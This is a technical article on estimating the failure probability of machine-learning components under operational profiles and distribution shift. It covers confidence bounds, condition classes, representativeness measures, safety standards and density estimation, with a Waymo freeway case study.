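# Operational profiles, distribution shift and conservative Bayesian reliability claims for machine learning

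## Why a measured error rate belongs to one input distribution

A machine learning component is software whose parameters are adjusted by an optimisation procedure until it gives the right output on most of a set of training examples. Railways and carmakers use these components to detect obstacles, and robots use them to recognise objects. None is right every time, so anyone approving one for a safety-related job needs to know how often it fails. The usual measure is the error rate, the share of test inputs on which the output was wrong.

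A measured error rate is an average over the test inputs, so it depends on their mix. If a camera system does worse at night than by day, a test set with more night scenes gives it a higher error rate, even though its parameters are unchanged. Reliability engineers therefore tie every error rate to a probability distribution over inputs. They call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, and the distribution used in testing the test profile. An error rate measured under the test profile is evidence about the error rate in use only to the extent that the two profiles match or someone can correct for the difference.

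### The failure probability per input

For classifiers, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the quantity at stake as the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi:

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs (for a camera, every image it could produce). The function $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, written as a probability density. For discrete inputs the integral becomes a sum. $\lambda$ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong when that input is drawn at random from the profile, and also the long-run fraction of errors over independent draws. Engineers of protection systems, such as the equipment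 that shuts down a nuclear reactor, have long called this quantity the probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is an event that requires the system to act.

The two factors under the integral have different owners. $I(x)$ depends on the component and on what counts as a correct answer; $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ depends on where and how people use it. Replace the second and keep the first, and $\lambda$ changes. This is easier to see after sorting the inputs into $m$ non-overlapping condition classes, such as rain at night in a city:

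$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,q_i$$

Class $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the inputs in use, and the component fails on a share $q_i$ of the inputs in that class. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, write the pfd of a nuclear protection system in this way, with one class for each type of plant incident. Depending on the weights, $\lambda$ can fall anywhere between the smallest and the largest $q_i$. Only a component that is equally reliable in every class has a failure probability that ignores the profile. (Finding the weights for a real environment is a large job in its own right.)

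Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a vendor who promises a customer in Germany that an image classifier will tell cats from dogs correctly 90% of the time. The classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each pick 1,000 images.

| Image set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy | Error rate |
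|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% | 6% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% | 14% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

One tester accepts the product and the other rejects it, although neither mislabelled an image or made an arithmetic error. If $c$ is the share of cats, the accuracy is $85 + 10c$ percent, so the classifier meets the promised 90% wherever cats make up at least half of the pictures. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, which gives an accuracy of about 90.7%. In a country with more dogs than cats, the same classifier would breach the contract. Either tester could have calculated the German figure by weighting the results for each animal by the real ratio, which is the simplest form of reweighting test results.

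The example assumes that the 95% and the 85% are fixed, which testers can seldom rely on. Dogs differ in coat and snout, and the classifier may do worse on some dogs than on others. Wiesbrock supposes that a third of German dogs are black, so that one picture in seven shows a black dog ($\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{3}$). A tester who photographed few black dogs could report the wrong accuracy even with the right ratio of cats to dogs.

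### Four ways in which deployment departs from testing

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the data in use. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and their correct answers $y$ can be factored as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and most standard terms for types of shift are defined by which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, notes that the cities where it currently operates have no appreciable snowfall. Suppose an engineer tests a pedestrian detector on data from those cities and then installs it somewhere with snowy winters. Snowy scenes become more common, but the correct label for any given scene stays the same. Each input also keeps its own chance of failure, so only the weights in the average change. If the test set includes some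 snowy scenes, the testers can account for the shift by reweighting their results. If it includes none, they cannot estimate $q_i$ for snow from those results, however they weight them.

The cats and dogs are an example of label shift, in which $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The two testers and the German public have different proportions of cats, but cats look the same across all three collections. The error rate for each animal therefore carries over from one mix to another, which makes the weighted averages in the table valid.

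Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and answer. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. For a program that flags hypertension from a patient's readings, the correct output at 135/85 changed from "no" to "yes". The patients and their readings stayed the same, so $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ in the integral above did not change, but $I(x)$ did, because "no" at 135/85 is now a failure. Reweighting old test results does not help, because their labels are out of date and someone has to label the data again.

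The last kind of shift comes from changes in sensors and data pipelines. Suppose a railway replaces the forward camera on its trains with a wider-angle model. A cow on the track at 200 metres now covers fewer pixels, although the cows, tracks and weather are the same as before. If $s$ is the scene and the camera turns it into an input $x = g(s)$, the new camera has changed $g$. This can be classed as covariate shift, because $P(x)$ has changed, but a profile defined by weather, light and track type would not reveal the change, even though the failure probability may have risen in every one of its classes. An update that compresses images more heavily before they reach the classifier can have the same effect, and the team that ships it may not know that a reliability claim depends on how the images are compressed.

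Real deployments mix these shifts. A robotaxi service that opens in a new city may encounter new weather, a different share of cyclists and road markings that mean something different there, all at once. Its cars may also have a new generation of cameras.

### What a run of failure-free tests supports

Even when the profiles match, a finite test leaves room for luck. Take a protection system that passes all of its $N$ tests. Its observed failure rate is zero, which nobody should believe as an estimate of the true one. Bishop and Povyakalo give the standard way to turn such a record into an upper confidence bound $q$:

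$$(1-q)^N = \alpha$$

The left side is the probability that a system with pfd $q$ gets through $N$ independent demands without failing. The assessor picks a small $\alpha$, say 0.05, and solves for $q$. Any system worse than that would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, which gives the working formula

$$q \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

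The approximation is slightly too high, so it is safe to use. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3, so 3,000 failure-free tests support a bound of one failure in 1,000 demands. At 99%, it is about 4.6, so the same bound requires 4,600 tests. Making the bound ten times tighter requires ten times as many tests.

Confidence here is a property of the procedure. If assessors repeated the whole test campaign many times and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true failure probability. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system under test has a failure probability below $q$. Bayesian methods can give a probability of that kind, but they need a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the failure probability before testing begins.

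IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing of this kind. For systems that face demands only rarely, Bishop and Povyakalo quote five assumptions that the standard attaches to the calculation:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands during operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent as regards whatever might make one of them fail.
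3. If the system does fail, the testers have a sufficient means of noticing it.
4. The number of tests is greater than 100.
5. No test fails.

A reactor protection system can satisfy most of these conditions. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. The right response is easy to check because each simulated incident ought to trip the reactor. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the computer-based primary protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed pfd of $10^{-3}$. By the formula, 5,000 demands without a failure would give that bound with about 99.3% confidence.

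Regulators ask for such numbers because the risk target applies to the whole plant or vehicle, and analysts can check it only by combining the failure probabilities of the parts, often in a fault tree. For example, British nuclear plants need a probabilistic safety assessment that uses a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the protection system, including its software.

Learned components fit the list much less well. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from one journey amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Checking the output usually requires a person to label each image. A clean record is also unlikely for a classifier like Wiesbrock's, which has a 9.3% error rate and would have about 6 chances in 100,000 of classifying even 100 random pictures without a mistake. Its makers can't fix the fault and start again as the reactor engineers do, because,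 as Wiesbrock points out, the error isn't in any particular line of a neural network. The Clopper–Pearson method can still give an upper bound on the error rate after any number of failures, though the bound is looser than it would be with none.

The assumption of equal distributions has no such ready substitute. A detector might work perfectly by day and fail on every night image. If it passes 4,600 daytime tests, the formula gives an upper bound of $10^{-3}$ on its failure probability at 99% confidence. That bound is correct for a fleet that drives only by day, but the failure probability is 0.3 for a fleet that takes 30% of its images at night. Another million daytime tests would make the bound more misleading for the second fleet, because they would lower it while the failure probability stayed at 0.3.

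### A strong average and a weak condition

Waymo's record in 2026 shows the same problem at full scale. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Outside researchers also find a large reduction. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

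These figures are averages over a particular mix of driving, and Waymo's breakdown shows large differences within it. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48% for rear-end collisions. Waymo corrects for part of the mismatch between its driving and the human benchmark by weighting the human crash rate by the areas where its cars drive most, since denser districts have more crashes. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are available only as annual averages. The human benchmark also excludes freeways.

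On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. A spokesperson, in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to similar incidents on May 18, after which the department had already imposed restrictions and Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo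 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

The crash statistics and the department's finding are compatible, partly because miles in closed work zones carry little weight in the fleet's average. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed work zone and that the injury-crash rate there is 100 times the fleet's average. Those miles would then account for 1% of the fleet's injury crashes, and leaving them out would change the 82% reduction by about 0.2 percentage points. The definitions of failure also differ. The department counts the incursion itself, while Waymo's headline figures include only crashes that hurt people, so they exclude cases where a car enters a closure and hits nobody.

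An error rate also depends on its denominator. In a federal recall report filed in June, Potter writes, Waymo described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. That is roughly one per 20 million miles over 271 million miles. But the hazard to a road crew is better measured by incursions per closure the cars approached, and there are far fewer closures than miles. Before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars dependably recognise work zones, emergency vehicles and other dangers on the road, and respond correctly. More miles on city streets would not provide that proof, even if they were free of incidents.

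## Describing the operational profile by operating conditions

Engineers sort inputs into condition classes because they cannot write down the probability of every image a camera might produce. They then estimate how often each class occurs, which gives the weights $p_i$ in $\lambda = \sum p_i q_i$. The approach comes from conventional software, where John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories set it out in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993) for products such as telephone switching systems. Musa started with the groups of customers and users, worked down to the operations they carry out and gave each operation a probability, so that testers could try operations about as often as people would use them. A telephone switch has a fixed set of operations chosen by its designers, but for a camera on a car, engineers have to decide which features of the outside world define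 the classes.

### Choosing factors and levels

The usual procedure is to pick factors, such as weather, road type, light and traffic, and divide each into levels. Each combination of levels is a condition class. Hazard analysis is one way to find the factors. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply it to automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a free space. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, use a fault tree to trace the events that could lead to it, and note the conditions that contribute to each event. In their analysis, whether the car detects an obstacle depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and the curvature of the road.

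The levels of each operating condition need boundaries and units. In the paper's table, rain has three levels, changing from light to moderate at 0.25 cm per hour and from moderate to heavy at 0.77 cm per hour. Fog has five levels, the densest being visibility below 60 metres. Speed has three, with boundaries at about 30 and 60 km/h. Together with two levels of vehicle lighting, five of ambient light and three of snow, this makes 1,350 combinations, not counting road types or pedestrians.

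### Allowed conditions and expected conditions

The operational design domain (ODD), which carmakers already write, resembles an operational profile. It lists the conditions under which a system is designed to work safely, such as dry roads at up to 50 km/h. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (TOD), the real conditions the system may meet where it is deployed. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two may overlap only partly and that the TOD is often broader. For example, a shuttle designed for dry roads may serve a town where it rains one day in three.

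They compare test data with the TOD only where it overlaps with the ODD. A failure probability calculated this way applies only while the shuttle stays within its ODD. The operator needs separate evidence about how often rain starts mid-journey and what the shuttle does then.

Even inside the overlap, an ODD specifies which conditions can occur but not how often. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives an ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function that peaks at that condition, and a new condition belongs to the ODD if the combined value of all these functions there reaches a threshold. Before fitting the functions, the method merges near-identical records, so a condition that a vehicle met once shapes the ODD as much as one it met 10,000 times. The resulting ODD suits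 a monitor that checks whether the vehicle is still inside it, but it provides no value for $p_i$. Two operators can use the same detector within the same ODD and still see different failure rates if the detector does worse at night and one of them drives more after dark.

### Estimating frequencies from limited data

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate the frequencies with Bayesian inference. Observers record $n$ independent moments of real operation and count the number $k_i$ that fall into class $i$. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of frequencies that add up to one. It has two settings: a mean $y_i$ for each class, which is the frequency the assessor expects, and a strength $s$, which states how many observations the assessor's opinion is worth. The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $s\,y_i + k_i$, so its mean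 is

$$E[p_i \mid k] = \frac{s\,y_i + k_i}{s + n}$$

Most assessors could not defend a single value of $s$, so they state a range. As $s$ increases, the posterior mean moves steadily from the observed share $k_i/n$ towards $y_i$, so the two ends of the range give the lowest and highest posterior means. The method also accepts a set of prior means.

The prior means can come from traffic surveys, weather archives or experts, but they have to respect the links between factors. The paper's example has five factors with two levels each, which makes 32 classes. Weather and speed depend on the type of road, and traffic depends on the time of day. A Bayesian network, a graph in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors that point to it, represents these links with 8 numbers instead of the 31 that a free choice would need. Take bad weather on an urban road at night, in heavy traffic,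 at 50 km/h or less:

$$0.40 \times 0.35 \times 0.375 \times 0.50 \times 0.65 \approx 1.7\%$$

The factors are the probabilities of an urban road, night, bad weather given an urban road, heavy traffic given night, and low speed given an urban road. Multiplying the overall shares of the five conditions, as if the conditions were independent, gives 0.74%, less than half the product of these factors.

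If 100 observations include 5 from this class and the strength lies between 5 and 20, the range in the paper, the posterior mean lies between 4.5% and 4.8%. If none of the 100 observations came from the class, the posterior mean would lie between 0.08% and 0.28%, so the class would keep a small weight.

The narrow first interval reflects only the assessor's doubt about the prior's strength. The posterior itself has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a safety claim needs the wider range that the method gives when it bounds the whole posterior and not just its mean. The method also assumes independent observations. If a car recorded its surroundings every second through one wet week, its roughly 600,000 records would be correlated and would give very little information about how often it rains.

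### The distance between a test suite and the profile

With the frequencies in hand, engineers can ask how representative a test suite is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the total variation distance:

$$D_{TV}(t, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |t_i - p_i|$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of the suite in class $i$. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of classes, and it ranges from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.05, the two probabilities for any group of classes differ by at most 5 percentage points. The result is an interval because the posterior mean depends on $s$.

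For the 32-class example, they generated 1,600 synthetic scenarios, with more of the difficult cases. They multiplied the weight of bad weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15, then rescaled the weights. They report a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045 and conclude that the suite is highly representative.

These distances are too small to reflect the oversampling. The weights raise bad weather from 30% of the prior profile to about 38% of the suite, so the distance between the prior profile and the suite must be at least 0.08. Over all 32 classes, it is about 0.106. The paper describes no separate sample of real driving, and its reported distances grow with the prior strength $s$ in proportion to $s/(s+1600)$. This would happen if the suite's own 1,600 counts were also used as the observations of the TOD, which would pull the estimated profile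 almost entirely onto the suite. If 1,600 independent observations of real traffic had matched the prior means, the distance would have been about 0.106 at every prior strength. The paper leaves the dependence between the two data sources to future work.

A distance of 0.106 is not necessarily a problem, because testers oversample difficult conditions to learn more about them and can reweight the results afterwards. The distance also doesn't account for how often the component fails in each class, so its effect on a failure bound has to be calculated separately.

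The distance also depends on the choice of classes, because merging classes can reduce it but never increase it. Suppose that a tester of Wiesbrock's pet classifier matches the German ratio of cats to dogs exactly but photographs no black dogs. With only two classes, cats and dogs, the distance is zero. If black dogs are a separate class, one seventh of the profile is missing from the tests and the distance is 0.14.

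### Building a profile from marginal frequencies

Wiesbrock's method for railways starts from figures that people can look up, such as how often fog occurs. A weather service can provide that figure, but seldom how often fog occurs at dusk on a curved freight line. The method is based on an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. For example, a track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Wiesbrock adds frequencies to the ontology and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON).

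The modeller enters the marginal frequency of each property, which is its overall frequency regardless of everything else, and states the dependencies in a simple form. An algorithm completes the two into a Bayesian network. Some dependencies are logical: it never snows when the temperature is warm or hot, so the algorithm gives those combinations as little probability as the marginals allow. Others follow a curve. Temperature $T$ rises towards midday and falls again, roughly along some function $F(t)$ of the time of day. Many joint distributions $\pi$ have the right marginals for temperature and time, and the algorithm picks the one that stays closest to the curve:

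$$\min_{\pi} \int |T - F(t)|\,d\pi(T,t)$$

This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software solves. Real temperatures scatter around the curve, so the modeller can add noise. The algorithm then rescales the result until the marginals are correct again.

The stated dependencies matter as much as the marginals. If 35% of driving takes place at night and 30% in bad weather, then anywhere from 0 to 30% could take place in both. If the two were independent, the figure would be 10.5%. The algorithm returns a single complete distribution even when the modeller has guessed the dependency wrongly. Wiesbrock suggests checking the dependencies against data with correlation and variance tests. The evidence for the method is still thin. It consists of an exploratory railway model in a research project called AI-LOK, and earlier experiments in which even rough frequencies gave better results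 than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of levels regardless of how common they are.

Once the network exists, testers draw condition classes from it at random, turn each into a concrete scene and run the component on it. Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests. Let $\lambda_0$ be the highest acceptable failure probability and $\lambda$ the one that the developers expect:

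$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\lambda_0(1-\lambda_0)}\right)^2}{(\lambda-\lambda_0)^2}$$

The $z$ values are standard normal quantiles that limit the risks of rejecting a good component and accepting a bad one. Both equal 1.645 for risks of 5%. With $\lambda_0$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\lambda$ at half that, the formula gives about 31,500 tests. The simple bound needs 3,000 failure-free tests, but a component this good would pass them all only 22% of the time.

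### When to stop splitting

Any set of classes could be finer. Wiesbrock adapts a stopping rule from conventional testing, the uniformity hypothesis: keep splitting until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from a class. The reason becomes clear when a class $i$ contains several sub-conditions $u$:

$$q_i = \sum_{u} r_{u \mid i}\,q_{iu}$$

Here $r_{u \mid i}$ is the share of sub-condition $u$ within the class and $q_{iu}$ is the failure probability there. If all the $q_{iu}$ are equal, it doesn't matter which members of the class the testers picked. Otherwise $q_i$ is an average over an unrecorded mix of sub-conditions, and its value may change between the test track and the road.

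Convenient round boundaries can easily break the rule. When Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted decision trees to simulation runs of the parking system, they found one limit of safe operation at 43.79 km/h, in the middle of their medium speed level. If most of the medium-speed cars in a test suite were slower than that, the result would be too favourable.

Splitting the classes further greatly increases the number of tests needed. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 classes. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 in every class, at 95% confidence for each, would take 177 million failure-free tests. With 1,600 observations of real traffic, nearly all of those classes would be empty, and their estimated frequencies would come almost entirely from the prior. Wiesbrock concedes that a systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources and recommends a model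 that is as fine as the engineers can manage. The hypothesis therefore remains an assumption, which a safety case should state and support with tests where possible.

### Representativeness in the standards

For cars, the main document on data is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clause on data covers a dataset's whole life, from safety analysis and requirements to verification, validation and maintenance. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a dataset is representative if "the distribution of data corresponds to the information in the environment" and is free of biases. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the document leaves the boundaries between levels to more specific standards or to expert judgement.

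The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and registered two projects for a full International Standard on October 7. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to cover definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to cover general requirements. Both are at an early stage, so the 2024 text is still the one carmakers can buy and apply.

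In aviation, the main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), it requires applicants to document how complete and representative their data must be, sample the data according to a distribution prescribed for the input space, and confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD. An aviation ODD in this sense therefore includes how often operating conditions occur. The concept paper names several statistical tests for comparing the data with the ODD but sets no thresholds. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that the concept paper also gives developers no format or method for describing the ODD.

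Stefani and colleagues made such a comparison on 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. The chi-squared test, which EASA names, was not useful because tiny deviations become statistically significant in a sample that large. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The team instead used two measures of the size of a mismatch, with their own ratings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum P \log (P/Q)$, compares the target shares $P$ with the observed shares $Q$. Cramér's V is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared statistic and $n$ is the sample size.

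| Parameter | Bins with any data | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Data can fill almost every bin and still have the wrong proportions, as the bearing data do. The same altitude data rate "fail" on one measure and "good" on the other, so an applicant who is free to choose the measure can pick the one that gives the better result. The targets came from expert judgement, so a poor score may mean that the target was wrong.

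Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time, which can miss a complete mismatch between the joint distributions. Suppose half of all tests are at night and half are in bad weather, and the same holds in use. If bad weather occurs only by day in the tests and only at night in use, both parameters match exactly, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 1.

Binding European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the specifications to individual fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the agency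 was moving towards these field-specific requirements in September 2026. EASA has also opened a third issue of its concept paper for comment.

### A factor nobody listed

Every method described so far depends on the list of factors. Wiesbrock gives an example in which a railway allows its system to miss a person on the track at most once in $10^8$ cases. The system misses people with light skin once in $10^{10}$ cases and people with dark skin twice in $10^8$, a 200-fold difference. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$ and the system passes. The test report would be accurate even though the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate.

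Wiesbrock's remedy is to add skin colour to the ontology and require the limit for each group separately, which works once someone has recognised that skin colour matters. If nobody has, and the railway installs the system in a region where 80% of people have dark skin, the miss rate rises to $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. The frequencies of weather, light and track type may be unchanged, in which case the total variation distance over the listed classes is zero. The shares $r_{u \mid i}$ in the formula for $q_i$ have changed inside every class, and reweighting the classes cannot correct for that.

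Hazard analysis finds some missing factors, but only those the analysts can imagine. Testers can also look for what the failures within a class have in common, though at a rate of one failure in $10^8$ they will have almost no failures to examine. A data-derived ODD like that of Christensen and colleagues can pick up unexpected relations between recorded parameters, but it would pick up one involving skin colour only if skin colour were recorded.

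How testers obtain their inputs matters more. Images drawn at random from the railway's own journeys contain unlisted factors in their natural proportions, so an overall failure rate measured on enough of them is right for those journeys even if the list is incomplete. Scenes generated from condition classes contain only the variation that the modeller and the rendering software put in. A railway that tests mainly in simulation therefore depends much more on its list of factors, and the obvious way to check that list is to use a sample of real images from the new region. Engineers can also estimate a distribution over the images themselves, since an unlisted factor may still affect the pixels.

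## Estimating the distribution of images and sensor data

Engineers who estimate the operational profile directly from images don't need to list operating conditions, but there are far too many possible images to estimate the frequency of each one from any dataset.

### Why counting fails

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) work through a small example in which the inputs are points in a unit square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. If each input had $d$ numbers instead of two, dividing the input space as finely would produce $250^d$ cells. Splitting each number's range only in half would still produce $2^d$ cells.

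| Input | Dimensions | Cells, 2 intervals each | Cells, 250 intervals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a square | 2 | 4 | 62,500 |
| Code of eight numbers | 8 | 256 | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 | 784 | $10^{236}$ | $10^{1,880}$ |
| Colour image, 256 × 256 | 196,608 | about $10^{59,000}$ | about $10^{471,000}$ |

Most of these cells contain noise that no camera would record, but excluding them still leaves far too many to estimate separately. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) estimates that about $10^{5,180}$ of the $10^{9,860}$ possible greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels belong to the distribution of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a million photographs, nearly every cell is empty and nearly every occupied cell holds a single image, so almost all the observed frequencies are zero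 or one in a million. Any usable method has to infer the density at one image from data about other images, which requires an assumption about how they are related.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) assumes that the density changes smoothly, so that inputs close to an observed one are about as likely as it is. It places a bump, the kernel $K$, on each of the $n$ observed inputs $X_j$ and averages the bumps:

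$$\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the kernels. If it is too small, the estimate spikes at the observed inputs, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs distinct conditions together. The bandwidth is usually chosen by cross-validation, which fits the estimate to part of the data at several bandwidths and keeps the one that gives the remaining data the highest likelihood. Zhao and colleagues arrived at $h = 0.2$ with a Gaussian kernel. They then calculated each cell's probability by multiplying the density at its centre by its area.

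That bandwidth is 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimate cannot show fine differences between neighbouring cells. A bump centred on a corner of the square also puts three quarters of its mass outside, where no input can occur, so the estimate is too low near the edges unless corrected.

To measure the error, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ inputs from the dataset with replacement, refit the estimate, repeat this many times and record how much the density at $x$ varies. As a share of the density itself, the variation is roughly

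$$\sqrt{\frac{\int K^2(u)\,du}{n h^d\,\mathrm{Op}(x)}}$$

so it is largest where inputs are rare. The bootstrap misses the error from smoothing, which is nearly the same in every refit.

Far from the data, the estimated density depends on the shape of the kernel. In two dimensions, ten bandwidths away from a lone observation, an exponential kernel gives a density about $10^{17}$ times higher than a Gaussian one. Cross-validation does little to help choose between them, because hardly any held-out points lie that far out. A safety engineer's estimate of the probability of a rare scene would therefore depend on the tail of a kernel that someone chose for convenience.

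These problems get worse as the number of dimensions, $d$, grows. For a density with two continuous derivatives, the typical error of the best KDE shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 64 times as much in 8, about 1,000 times as much in 16 and more than $10^{118}$ times as much in 784.

### Compressing images before estimating their density

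Dong and colleagues reduce the dimension first, on the grounds that the features of an image determine its label and the individual pixels do not. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which an encoder reduces an image to a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The procedure has three steps:

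1. Train the VAE on the collected images and encode each of them. The codes have 8 numbers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and also for 256 × 256 colour images from a simulated underwater vehicle. They have 16 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.
2. Fit a KDE to the codes.
3. Decode each code into a clean image, and give the small region of pixel space around that image a weight equal to the estimated density of its code.

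The weights then go into a reliability model along with test results for each region.

KDE is feasible in eight dimensions, but the profile now describes codes instead of images. In the underwater case, each number in the code replaces about 24,600 numbers in the image. Dong and colleagues observe that the rebuilt images preserve the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background. However, the VAE has no information about which details make the detector fail. An object 10 pixels across covers 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, so the encoder can drop it with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Images with and without such objects may then share a code, in which case the estimated profile will stay the same when the objects become more common, even if the detector tends to miss them.

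Engineers can train one model to predict the component's past failures from the images and another to predict them from the codes. If only the first succeeds, the codes have lost information relevant to failures. The bootstrap cannot detect this loss because it measures only how well the KDE fits the codes.

Even that error is hard to dismiss, because in 16 dimensions, at the rate given above, going from 1,000 images to 50,000 reduces a KDE's error by only about a third. In the version for images, Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the profile are negligible compared with the error from testing only a sample of regions. They defend this assumption for cases where the estimators are fairly reliable and the sample is much smaller than the dataset.

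Their weighting also counts frequency twice if the images are a random sample of operation. They choose regions at random from those around the collected images, so common kinds of image already appear more often, and then they weight each region by its density. Suppose that two kinds of image make up 80% and 20% of operation and that their codes fill regions of equal size. The weighted average would give them 94% and 6% of the weight.

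### Generative models that return a likelihood

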